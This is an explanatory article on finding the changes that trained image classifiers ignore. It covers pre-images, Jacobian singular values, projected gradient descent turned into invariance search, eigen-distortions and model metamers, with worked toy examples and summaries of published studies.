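# Recovering what a trained neural network ignores with adversarial-style optimisation

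## What it means for a network to ignore a change

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goose" or "cup". Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces one score per label, called a logit. The network returns the label with the highest logit. Training adjusts the constants inside the layers, called weights, until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of pictures. There are far more possible pictures than labels, so any classifier gives the same answer to many different pictures. The changes to a picture that don't change the network's answer are called its invariances. Engineers design in a few of these, but most emerge during training, and researchers have to recover them from the trained network.

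The changes a network ignores can be hard to guess. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They then built a set of pictures that look to a person like quite different things, but the network gave them all exactly the same probabilities across the 1,000 classes. The network was about as accurate as the widely used ResNet-18, mislabelling 29.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs compared with ResNet-18's 30.4%.

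Many methods for finding such pictures borrow tools from work on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, usually slightly, so that the network's answer changes but the right answer stays the same. For example, a network might label a photograph of a goose as a dog after someone adds faint noise to it. To find the noise, an attacker typically computes the gradient of a score with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel value rises. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the weights, whereas an attack keeps them fixed and changes the picture.

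Something outside the network has to determine the true class of each input. The function that does this is usually called the oracle. In practice it is a human judge or, for some problems, an exact algorithm.

### Three sets of equivalent inputs

Let *f* stand for the part of the network's computation under study, *x* for a reference input and *δ* for a change to it. The network is invariant to *δ* at *x*, within a tolerance *ε*, if the distance between *f*(*x* + *δ*) and *f*(*x*) is at most *ε*. With *ε* = 0 the invariance is exact. The definition is incomplete until someone has chosen *f*, and Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish three choices, each with its own set of equivalent inputs, or pre-image:

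- The layer pre-image of *x* holds all inputs that give the same activations as *x* at a chosen layer.
- The logit pre-image holds all inputs that give the same logits.
- The class pre-image holds all inputs that give the same predicted class.

The layer pre-image lies inside the logit pre-image, which lies inside the class pre-image. If two inputs give identical activations at some layer, the later layers receive identical numbers and compute identical logits. Identical logits have the same highest entry, so the two inputs also get the same class. By the same reasoning, an earlier layer's pre-image lies inside a later layer's. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that a feedforward model cannot recover a difference that an earlier stage has erased, so invariance can grow from stage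 to stage but cannot shrink. This nesting requires the chosen layer to carry everything that the later layers use. In networks with connections that skip layers, Feather and colleagues matched activations only at stages where all the branches meet.

The reverse inclusions generally fail, as a toy network with two inputs shows. Its hidden layer applies the ReLU function to each input, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. The first logit is the sum of the two hidden values, and the second is always 1.5. The reference input (2, −1) gives hidden values (2, 0) and logits (2, 1.5), so the network predicts class 1.

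The layer pre-image of this input is every point (2, *t*) with *t* at or below zero, a ray pointing straight down from (2, 0). The logit pre-image is every point whose hidden values sum to 2. It consists of that ray, the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and a second ray running left from (0, 2). The class pre-image is every point whose hidden values sum to more than 1.5, which is a region of the plane.

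Real layers behave less uniformly. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) proved that the pre-image of a single ReLU layer can be one point, a bounded region or an unbounded one, depending on the input. With a first layer of only 100 units, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 6 and into a 4 without altering any of the layer's activations. But with a layer of 3,500 units, they assumed that a digit image, which had 784 pixels, was the only member of its pre-image if it activated at least 784 units. Among images that activated between 723 and 784 units, they found both bounded and unbounded pre-images.

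### Level sets and the number of free directions

A level set is the set of all inputs that give a chosen score the same value, like a contour line on a map. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses level sets of the network's confidence in a class and gives a short argument relating them to gradients. The score is constant along any smooth curve that stays inside a level set, so its rate of change along the curve is zero. By the chain rule, that rate is also the dot product of the gradient with the direction of the curve, so the two are perpendicular. Wherever the gradient is not zero, the level set has one dimension fewer than the input space.

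A standard ImageNet classifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel, so its input space has 150,528 dimensions, and the level set of one score has 150,527. The gradients of all 1,000 logits form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most 1,000, so at least 150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528 independent input directions leave every logit unchanged to first order.

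Moving from directions to a surface of equivalent images requires a regular point, where the Jacobian exists and keeps the same rank nearby. Around such a point, the logit pre-image is a surface with at least 149,528 dimensions. It has exactly that many if the rank is the full 1,000, the case that Benfenati and Marta (2021) define as a submersion in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided cells and computes a linear function within each, a fact that Behrmann and colleagues use. A step along a free direction therefore changes no logit until it reaches the wall of the cell.

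Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, proved a result closely related to the question of how common regular points are. For the class probabilities of ReLU classifiers, the points where the rank changes or the function has a kink form a set of measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never lands on one. In their experiments, however, the network's training images lay close to these points on average.

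The same subtraction works for other data sets. The image sizes and class counts in the table come from *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021). MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and the two CIFAR sets consist of small colour photographs.

| Data set | Numbers per image | Logits | Least dimension of the logit pre-image at a regular point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 774 |
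| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 3,062 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 2,972 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 149,528 |

Fixing the probabilities instead of the logits frees one more dimension, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The class pre-image has the full 150,528 dimensions, because unless two classes tie for the highest logit, a small enough change to the input in any direction keeps the same logit highest.

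These figures follow from having many inputs and few outputs, so an untrained network satisfies the same lower bound. They count directions but don't measure how far an image can move along each one, and some directions end almost at once because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The figures also don't describe what the equivalent images look like. When Grementieri and Fioresi moved MNIST digits along directions of constant probability, the digits filled with noise and soon became meaningless to the eye, while the classifier's confidence stayed high. One has to search the surface to find out whether it also contains images of other recognisable objects.

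### Invariances the task needs and others it does not

A classifier needs invariances to be useful. Feather and colleagues give two examples: recognising an object requires ignoring its pose and the direction of the light, and recognising a word requires ignoring who is speaking. Jacobsen and colleagues define which changes a network should ignore by reference to an oracle, which gives the right answer for any input. A change is a nuisance if the oracle's answer stays the same and semantic if it does not. A network should ignore nuisance changes, but if it ignores a semantic change, the result is an invariance-based adversarial example, an input whose right answer has changed while the network's has not. Whether a change is a nuisance also depends on the task, since colour is irrelevant to reading digits but essential for telling a ripe tomato from a green one.

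Ordinary training doesn't force a network to separate the two kinds of change. It rewards correct answers on the training pictures, which a network can give while ignoring features that a person would consider decisive. Feather and colleagues found signs of this with model metamers, which are inputs synthesised to match a natural input's activations at a chosen layer. People often could not recognise metamers made from the late layers, and other networks tended to fail on the same ones, which suggests that each network has its own invariances beyond those the task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images optimised to match several networks at once were more recognisable, as one would expect if the networks share the invariances the task requires and differ in the rest. Agreement between networks is still weaker evidence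 than an oracle's verdict, because networks trained on the same photographs can wrongly ignore the same changes.

### Exact or approximate, local or global, output or layer

Claims about invariance differ in strength, first in how much output change they allow, and much of the apparent disagreement between findings comes from treating stronger and weaker claims as the same. Behrmann and colleagues call a network "invariant" to a change only if the output stays exactly the same (*ε* = 0), and "robust" to it if the output moves by no more than a small positive *ε*. A function that copies its first input and multiplies its second by 0.001 has no exact invariance, because it never gives two different inputs the same output, yet a change of 100 in the second input shifts the output by only 0.1. Large networks can behave similarly. Behrmann and colleagues point to an ImageNet classifier that is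 invertible up to its last layer, and so discards nothing before it, but barely responds to many directions of change. A search that stops when the outputs nearly match can establish only approximate invariance, and its result is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance.

A claim that a network ignores a change can be local, covering small changes around one input, or global, covering inputs that may lie far apart. In the toy network, (2, −1) and (−1, 2) have identical logits, and a bent path through (2, 0) and (0, 2) joins them without altering either logit. The straight line between them passes through (0.5, 0.5), where the hidden values sum to 1 and the answer changes to class 2. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) shows that the set of inputs producing one output can consist of several disconnected pieces, so two inputs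 with equal outputs may have no path of constant output between them.

The toy network's bent path is a fair guide to what happens with real photographs. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) took pairs of photographs that an ImageNet classifier confidently placed in the same class and blended one into the other. Partway along, the network's loss (a measure of how little probability it gives to that class) usually rose to a peak. They then adjusted the blend at the peak by gradient descent, changing pixel values by a few per cent at most, and the two straight segments from the adjusted blend to the original photographs had a loss below 0.001. This shows that the photographs are connected within the class pre-image at high confidence, but not that the logits stayed equal along the way.

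If two images produce the same logits, the network has discarded the difference between them somewhere, and matching activations at a given layer mean it has done so by that layer. Later layers cannot recover a discarded difference, so the network discards it at the first layer where the activations match.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Writers on neural networks use "black box" in two independent senses. A network can be a black box because people do not understand how it reaches its answers, even when they can see every weight. A system can also be a black box because outsiders can only submit inputs and read outputs, without seeing its weights, activations or gradients. For example, a network whose weights anyone can download may be a black box only in the first sense, and a three-line rule behind a web form may be one only in the second.

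Recovering invariances addresses the first problem. Most of the methods assume the second does not arise, because they need gradients and therefore white-box access, meaning access to the network's internals. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses "black box" in the limited-access sense. Its method works without gradients, partly so that it can be applied to living brains, where a neurophysiologist can show an image and record some neurons but has no weights from which to compute gradients.

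### Why a list of transformations misses so much

Researchers have traditionally studied invariance by choosing transformations in advance and applying them with increasing strength. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) tested two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and a ResNet, this way, using transformations that included shifts, rotation, scaling, zoom, brightness, contrast, blur and noise. Both networks tolerated each transformation up to a threshold that depended on the class. Oranges were still recognised after rotation by any angle, while for some symmetrical objects the network's confidence fell as they were rotated and recovered at 180 degrees. Such tests are easy to run, and their results are easy to describe because each concerns a known transformation.

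Such tests can confirm or refute only the invariances that the experimenter thought to check. Bunne and colleagues instead trained a small network to find the strongest transformations that a classifier would tolerate, but they restricted it to affine changes of position and colour. Two matrices with 18 adjustable entries between them describe every such change, so from one reference image the method can reach a set of at most 18 dimensions, within a logit pre-image that may have 149,528. Adding more kinds of transformation would raise that limit only a little. Feather and colleagues point out that without a general method that doesn't need a specific hypothesis, networks might have many invariances that humans lack and nobody would know.

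Tausani and colleagues directly compared searching for changes that a unit ignores with applying a list of transformations. They took 77 output units of a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images so that small perturbations do not change the answer) and synthesised a reference image for each unit that excited it strongly. They then searched for images that differed from the reference as much as possible in pixel values but preserved the unit's response. These images were farther from the reference than rotated, translated or scaled versions of it, and they disturbed the response less than the most extreme of those transformations did.

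The invariance was loose, though. The response still fell by 34% on average, and the search constrained only one unit, leaving the other 999 free to change. Many of the images it found differed from the reference mainly in luminance and contrast, and a longer list of changes would have covered these. When Tausani and colleagues instead searched for images that differed as much as possible in the network's deeper layers, they found changes of texture and viewpoint, and pictures with several copies of the object. An affine change of position and colour cannot produce any of these.

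## How an attack becomes a search for invariance

An adversarial attack looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. A search for invariance looks for the largest change that leaves the answer as it was. Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018), in *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, set these problems side by side and proposed searching for large harmless changes as a way to find out which parts of a picture a classifier relies on. If ‖*δ*‖ stands for the length of a change *δ*, the two problems are:

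- **Attack:** make ‖*δ*‖ as small as possible, provided that *x* + *δ* and *x* get different classes.
- **Invariance search:** make ‖*δ*‖ as large as possible, provided that *f*(*x* + *δ*) stays within the tolerance *ε* of *f*(*x*).

A score with two inputs shows how the problems differ. Let the score be *x*₁² + *x*₂² and the reference input be (3, 4), which scores 9 + 16 = 25. The inputs that score 25 form a circle of radius 5 around the origin, so a search's results are easy to compare with the complete invariance.

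Suppose a classifier answers "large" if the score is at least 30.25 and "small" otherwise. The smallest attack moves the reference 0.5 straight outwards, to (3.3, 4.4). No shorter change alters the answer, so the attack's length is also the radius of a ball of harmless changes. Hara and colleagues make this point about attacks in general. But much larger changes can leave the score the same. The point (−3, −4) is 10 away from the reference and also scores 25.

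### Projected gradient descent

Many attacks fix the size of the allowed change in advance and then make the network's loss as high as possible. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It works as follows:

1. Choose the allowed set, for example all images in which no pixel value differs from the reference by more than a fixed budget.
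2. Start from a random image in that set.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
4. Raise each pixel value by a small step *α* if its gradient is positive, and lower it by *α* if its gradient is negative.
5. Move any pixel value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss stops rising.

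Each round computes *x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ))), where *L* is the loss and Π is the projection. The method performs gradient ascent on the loss, and is called "descent" because this is equivalent to descent on the negative of the loss.

In the two-input example, suppose the attack tries to raise the score, starting from the reference, with a budget of 0.2 per input and a step of 0.1. The gradient is (2*x*₁, 2*x*₂), or (6, 8) at the reference, so the attack increases both inputs. It moves to (3.1, 4.1) and then to (3.2, 4.2). A third step would reach (3.3, 4.3), which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (3.2, 4.2), where the score is 27.88.

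An invariance search keeps the gradients and the projection but exchanges the objective and the constraint:

| | Attack | Invariance search |
|---|---|---|
| What the search increases | Change in the output | Distance from the reference |
| What the search limits | Distance from the reference | Change in the output |
| Shape of the allowed set | A box or ball with a simple formula | A level set or pre-image that depends on the whole network |
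| Usual start | At or near the reference | Away from the reference |

The exchange makes the projection harder, because returning an image to a level set takes further gradient steps through the network, whereas returning it to a box takes one operation per pixel. The starting point also has to change, because squared distance from the reference has zero gradient at the reference, so a search that starts exactly there has no direction to move in. Tausani and colleagues started their attacks at the reference image and their invariance searches from random inputs.

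Random starts matter more in an invariance search than in an attack. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses were nearly equal, but the changes that produced them were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. An attacker needs only one such change, but someone mapping an invariance wants to know the whole set of them, and each run finds only one.

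### Why harmless directions are perpendicular to the gradient

For a small change *δ*, the new score is approximately the old score plus the dot product of the gradient with *δ*. For a given length of *δ*, this dot product is largest when *δ* points along the gradient, which is why attacks follow the gradient. The dot product is zero when *δ* is perpendicular to the gradient, and therefore tangent to the level set, so any change in the score shrinks with the square of the step's length.

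At (3, 4) the gradient (6, 8) has length 10. A step of 0.5 along it reaches (3.3, 4.4) and raises the score to 30.25. A step of 0.5 at right angles reaches (2.6, 4.3), where the score is 25.25. The extra 0.25 is the square of the step's length, and it appears because the circle curves away from the straight tangent step, which ends slightly outside it. Moving about 0.025 back towards the origin returns the score to 25.

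Without that correction, the errors add up. Ten perpendicular steps of 0.5 raise the score to 27.5. Twenty steps of 0.25 cover the same distance and raise it to only 26.25, but need twice as many gradient computations. With a correction after each step, about 63 steps of 0.5 go all the way round the circle.

The same geometry helps explain why random noise is a weak attack. In a space of *n* dimensions, the part of a random step that lies along the gradient is typically 1/√*n* of the step's length. That is about 1/28 for an MNIST digit and 1/388 for an ImageNet photograph, so nearly all the noise falls in directions with no first-order effect on the score.

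Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared adversarial attacks with random noise in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Attacks that changed pixels by about 0.06 on average reduced the accuracy of small classifiers to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. A first-order approximation explains only part of this result, because noise that large moves the image far outside the region where the approximation holds.

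### Three ways to hold the output fixed

A penalty is the simplest way to combine the two aims. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this constrained problem as potentially very difficult to solve. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised *c* times the size of the change plus the loss for the chosen label, and searched for a value of *c* at which the label changed.

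The corresponding invariance search maximises the squared distance from the reference minus *λ* times the squared error in the output. In the circle example, *λ* = 0.01 gives the point (−6, −8), where the output is 100. The output is about 26 with *λ* = 1 and about 25.1 with *λ* = 10. No finite weight gives exactly 25, because a tiny outward step from the circle increases the distance and adds almost no penalty. A penalty search therefore needs a separate check of how much the output has changed.

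A hard constraint fixes the permitted output error in advance. The search takes a step that increases the distance, removes the part of the step that lies along the output's gradient, and then corrects the remaining error. On the circle, this leads to (−3, −4), the farthest point with a score of 25. Level Set Traversal, the algorithm of Balasubramanian and colleagues, also alternates perpendicular steps with corrections, but it moves toward a chosen target image.

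A hard constraint can also be too strict. Hara and colleagues found that when a classifier has several similar classes, such as dog breeds, forbidding any switch between them can make their shared features look more rigid than they are. They therefore allowed some violation of the constraint, with a penalty.

A two-objective search, such as the Stretch-and-Squeeze method of Tausani and colleagues, keeps distance and output error separate. It looks for Pareto-optimal inputs, where no other input does better on one quantity without doing worse on the other. In the circle example, these inputs form a ray from (−3, −4) outwards through (−6, −8), and each penalty weight gives one point on it. The two-objective search needs no weight beforehand, but someone still has to decide afterwards how much output error to accept.

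### Each search finds only some of the invariance

Exactly one point of the circle, (−3, −4), is on the Pareto-optimal ray. The point (5, 0) also scores 25, but it is only about 4.5 from the reference, so any search that maximises distance discards it. Someone who saw just that search's result might conclude that the score ignores only the signs of its inputs.

Changing the objective changes which point the search finds. Suppose the objective is only to reduce the squared difference between the score and 25, and the search starts at (1, 0). The gradient there points along the first axis, so the second input stays at 0 and the search ends at (5, 0). A search that starts at (0, −2) ends at (0, −5), and one that starts at the origin stays there because the gradient is zero.

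Each result is a true member of the invariance, but the search's objective and starting point determine which one it finds. Finding the whole circle requires searching from many different starting points, following the curve, or guessing the general rule and then testing it.

### Many outputs and the singular values of the Jacobian

A classifier has many outputs, and a small step perpendicular to one output's gradient can still change the others. To first order, a small input change *δ* changes the outputs by *Jδ*, where *J* is the Jacobian, so *δ* leaves every output unchanged only if it is perpendicular to every row of *J*.

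The singular value decomposition of *J* sorts input directions by how strongly they affect the outputs. It gives a set of mutually perpendicular directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, each of length 1. The singular value *σ*ᵢ is the distance the outputs move, to first order, per unit step along *v*ᵢ. The squared movement for any small *δ* is:

‖*Jδ*‖² = *σ*₁²(*v*₁ · *δ*)² + *σ*₂²(*v*₂ · *δ*)² + …

A direction with a singular value of zero has no first-order effect on the outputs, and one with a small singular value has little. The direction with the largest singular value changes the outputs most overall. These directions are also the eigenvectors of *J*ᵀ*J*, with eigenvalues *σ*ᵢ².

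If the two-input example gains a second output equal to *x*₁, the rows of the Jacobian at (3, 4) are (6, 8) and (1, 0), and its singular values are about 10 and 0.8. Neither is zero, so every direction changes at least one output. The outputs are 25 and 3 only at (3, 4) and (3, −4). No path of constant output joins these two points, so a search that follows such paths cannot get from one to the other.

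Dividing the second output by 100 lowers the smaller singular value to about 0.008, but the same two points are still the only exact matches. Singular values therefore depend on the units of the outputs.

The class probabilities of an ImageNet classifier have at most 999 sensitive directions, one fewer than the number of logits. According to *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), the most sensitive direction points towards the boundary between two classes when the input is near that boundary and far from any others.

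The number of nonzero singular values doesn't show how much they differ in size, and the differences can be large. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) therefore summarises their distribution in one number, the Jacobian effective rank. Of the four networks whose singular values it plots, Barlow Twins, which was trained without labels, had values that were unusually similar in size, so it was about equally sensitive to many directions.

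### Eigen-distortions

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017), Berardino, Ballé and colleagues used this decomposition to compare networks with human vision. For a given photograph and layer, they computed the changes to which the layer was most and least sensitive. They called these changes eigen-distortions and treated them as predictions of the distortions people would notice most and least.

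The matrix *J*ᵀ*J* is usually too large to store. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has over 22 billion entries. Berardino and colleagues avoided storing it with power iteration, which only requires multiplying the matrix by one image at a time. They started from random noise, multiplied it by the matrix, rescaled the result to length 1, and repeated these steps until the result converged to the most sensitive direction. To find the least sensitive direction, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of the matrix and ran the procedure again.

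For the original single score, the matrix at (3, 4) has rows (36, 48) and (48, 64), with eigenvalues 100 and 0. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (36, 48), which rescales to the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the gradient. Subtracting 100 from each diagonal entry gives rows (−64, 48) and (48, −36). Multiplying that matrix by (1, 0) and rescaling gives (−0.8, 0.6), the direction along the circle.

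A layer with fewer outputs than the image has pixels always has many directions with an eigenvalue of zero. Power iteration then converges to a mixture of them that depends on the starting noise, so the "least noticeable" distortion is one sample from a large set.

Berardino and colleagues tested the predictions by showing people an original photograph and a distorted copy and asking which looked more distorted. They varied the strength of each distortion to find the level at which people answered correctly 75% of the time. If a layer resembles human vision, this level should be much higher for the distortion predicted to be least noticeable than for the one predicted to be most noticeable.

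Early layers of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, did better on this test than deep layers. The distortions predicted to be least noticeable were generally easier for people to see when they came from deeper layers, so the deep layers were insensitive to changes that people readily detected. Some of this mismatch may arise because the calculation strictly applies only to very small changes, while people can only judge changes large enough to see. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) points out the same restriction to small changes in a similar analysis of networks that predict brain responses.

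The test also separated models that ordinary evaluation could not. Berardino and colleagues fitted a network with 436,908 parameters and a 12-parameter model of early visual processing to human ratings of distorted images. The two models predicted ratings of new images about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 for the network and 0.82 for the small model. But the small model's eigen-distortions matched human sensitivity much better. Two models can thus perform similarly on a standard set of images and still ignore quite different changes.

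### Later uses of the same matrix

Eigen-distortions describe one model at a time, and two models with similar eigen-distortions may still differ in their sensitivity to other distortions. In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) looked for the pair of distortions that would best separate a group of models. For each model they took the ratio of its sensitivities to the two distortions, and chose the pair that made the logarithm of this ratio vary most across the group. The chosen pair clearly separated four simple models of early vision that random distortions barely distinguished. The method also found differences between standard and adversarially trained deep networks.

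Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used the sensitive directions to measure how different two images look. They took features from the first block of DINOv2-S, a network that converts images into general-purpose features, and measured how strongly small changes in them affected the network's final output. Averaged over 100 photographs, 64 of the 384 feature directions accounted for 76.5% of the sensitivity. The measure keeps only those 64.

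This raised the measure's correlation with human ratings on a standard image database from 0.784 to 0.850. For one photograph, colour noise and heavy JPEG compression caused almost the same pixel error, but people judged the compressed version far worse. The full measure, which also compares the network's final outputs, gave the compressed version four times the distance of the noisy one. In this case the network's low sensitivity to noise matched human judgement.

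Saini and colleagues also calculated that at least 89% of pixel directions have no first-order effect on the part of the measure based on these features. The figure is this high because they kept only 64 numbers for each patch of 588 pixel values, so it describes the measure more than the network's own invariances.

### From directions to paths

Eigen-distortions describe the immediate surroundings of an image. A search that goes farther has to recompute the free directions as it moves, because the set of equivalent inputs usually curves, as Benfenati and Marta show with small networks. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to transformers, which process an input as a sequence of patches or words. At each step, the algorithm computes *J*ᵀ*J*, picks a random direction with an eigenvalue of zero and moves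 along it. The default step length is 1 divided by the largest singular value.

On the circle, this rule gives a first step of 0.1 and raises the score by 0.01. The algorithm doesn't correct such errors, so 1,000 steps would raise the score from 25 to about 33.5. Smaller steps reduce the drift but make the search slower, and each step already requires a lot of computation. The computation needed to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the input size, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies it by eight.

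Benfenati and colleagues' eigenvector method took about 339 seconds to produce 1,000 images from one MNIST digit. In the same time, a trial-and-error search that added random changes and checked the label produced up to 36,000. Most of these were blank or nearly blank, and only about 19 per digit varied enough in brightness to be useful. All 1,000 images from the eigenvector method varied enough, but that doesn't show that a person could recognise a digit in them.

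Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, pointed out that a search for matching images can reveal only excessive invariance. For example, if a network simply copies the pixels, any image that matches its output is identical to the reference, so the match looks perfect even though the network has none of the invariances that recognition requires.

They therefore tested how a layer treats a known transformation, such as a small shift. They took a photograph and its shifted copy and looked for the geodesic, the shortest path between the two in the layer's activations. If the layer represents shifts simply, the images along this path should show the object moving smoothly. Otherwise, they may look like a double exposure of the two endpoints.

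Many sequences of images can produce the same path in the activations, so Hénaff and Simoncelli chose the one with the shortest path in pixel values. They started by blending the two photographs, then adjusted the intermediate images to shorten the path in the activations. They then shortened the path in pixel values, removing the part of each step that would change the activation path to first order, and corrected the remaining error.

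On the circle, a sequence from (3, 4) to (−3, 4) starts as a straight line whose midpoint, (0, 4), scores 16. The adjustment moves the midpoint to (0, 5), and the finished sequence follows the shorter arc between the endpoints.

The method produced double exposures when applied to a middle layer of VGG16, for a shift of 8 pixels, a rotation of 4 degrees and an enlargement of 10%. Hénaff and Simoncelli traced the fault to max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region. When they replaced it with a smoother average of squared activations, the intermediate images followed all three transformations closely.

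## Matching a model's internal activations

Eigen-distortions and path-following searches start at a reference image and move away from it. A search can also start from an unrelated image, usually random noise, and adjust the pixels until a chosen layer has nearly the same activations as it has for the reference. The resulting image is an approximate member of the reference's pre-image at that layer, even if the two images look very different.

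Feather and colleagues called such images model metamers, a name taken from the study of colour vision. In that field, metamers are lights that contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical because they have the same effect on the eye's three types of colour receptor. Similarly, a model metamer differs from its reference image but has the same effect on a layer of the network.

### From noise to a matching image

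Let *A* be the activations that the reference image produces at the chosen layer, and *A*′ those that the current image produces. The search reduces the normalised distance between them:

‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖

A value of 0 is a perfect match, and 0.1 means that the remaining error is a tenth as long as the reference activations. Feather and colleagues ran the search on images as follows:

1. Feed the reference image to the network and record *A*.
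2. Start from an image of random noise, with pixel values close to mid-grey.
3. Compute the gradient of the normalised distance with respect to the pixel values, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Move the pixel values against the gradient, by a step of length 1 at most. Halve this limit after every 3,000 steps.
5. Stop after 24,000 steps. Keep the image only if its activations match the reference far better than those of unrelated images do and the network puts both in the same class.

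The loss has no term that rewards distance from the reference, so the result differs from the reference only where some of the starting noise can remain while the layer's activations still match. Early layers discard little information, so their metamers usually look almost the same as the reference. Feather and colleagues started from noise because it doesn't favour any class of object.

The toy network with two inputs and a ReLU layer shows how the noise survives. Its reference input (2, −1) has hidden values (2, 0). When the search starts at (1, −3), the hidden values are (1, 0), so only the first is wrong. The search raises the first input to 2 and leaves the second alone, stopping at (2, −3). When it starts at (1, 3), it also has to lower the second input, and it stops close to (2, 0), as soon as the second hidden value reaches zero. Both results lie on the ray of inputs that match the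 reference exactly, but neither run shows how far the ray extends.

Starting at (−1, −3) causes a different problem. Both hidden values are zero, and small changes to the inputs leave them at zero, so the gradient is zero even though the first hidden value should be 2. Feather and colleagues had the same problem in large networks, where the starting noise left many units at zero. When they matched activations just after a ReLU, they computed the gradient as if that ReLU passed negative numbers through unchanged. In the toy network, this lets the first input rise from −1 to 2.

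### Image priors and feature adversaries

The method goes back to *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), in which Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from a network's activations. They added two regularisers to the loss to make the reconstructions look more natural. One penalises pixel values far from the average. The other, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search towards smooth images rather than speckled ones. Feather and colleagues' version adds up the squares of these differences, so a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0 and 1 has a total variation of 3, while a smooth ramp of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 has a total variation of ⅓.

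A regulariser makes it harder to tell why a reconstruction looks the way it does. If the reconstruction shows a recognisable goose, the layer may have kept the information that makes a goose recognisable, or the regulariser may have excluded unrecognisable images that match the activations equally well. Feather and colleagues wanted to test the network alone, so they left regularisers out of their main experiments.

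They also found that smoothness penalties tended to make the match worse. With the heaviest penalty, only 2 of 400 images made from the first stage of AlexNet matched well enough to keep. Lighter penalties produced usable images, but the activations of these images still tended to match less closely than those of images made without a penalty.

Sabour and colleagues use the same kind of loss to make "feature adversaries", but they start from a photograph of a different class from the reference. If the reference is a goose, for example, the search might start from a photograph of a dog and make small changes until the layer's activations match those of the goose. The result is an ordinary adversarial example relative to the dog photograph. It is also an invariance-based one relative to the goose photograph, because the correct label has changed from goose to dog but the network's prediction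 has not.

If the search starts from an image of a dog and makes only small changes, the result is certain to look wrong to people. A search that starts from noise isn't biased towards a wrong object, so it can end at a clear goose, an unrecognisable texture or something in between. The outcome then depends more on the network.

### Testing metamers on people

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in each image rather than judge whether the metamer and the reference looked the same. People can use any visible difference to tell two pictures apart, including differences that don't matter for recognition, and a network trained only to recognise objects need not preserve those differences. But if people share the network's invariances, they should still recognise every metamer of a bear as a bear.

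The first experiment had 22 participants and used five networks trained on ImageNet. The second had 21 participants and used five others trained on larger data sets. The reference images were 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one stage of one network.

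For all ten networks, people's accuracy fell from stage to stage and was close to chance, about 6%, at the last stages. The networks still classified the same images as accurately as the original photographs. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no detectable pattern, so the images didn't consistently suggest another object.

Poor matches don't explain why people recognised few of the metamers. The metamers' activations typically had correlations close to 1 with those of the references, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Changing the optimisation procedure changed how the images looked, but people still recognised few of them.

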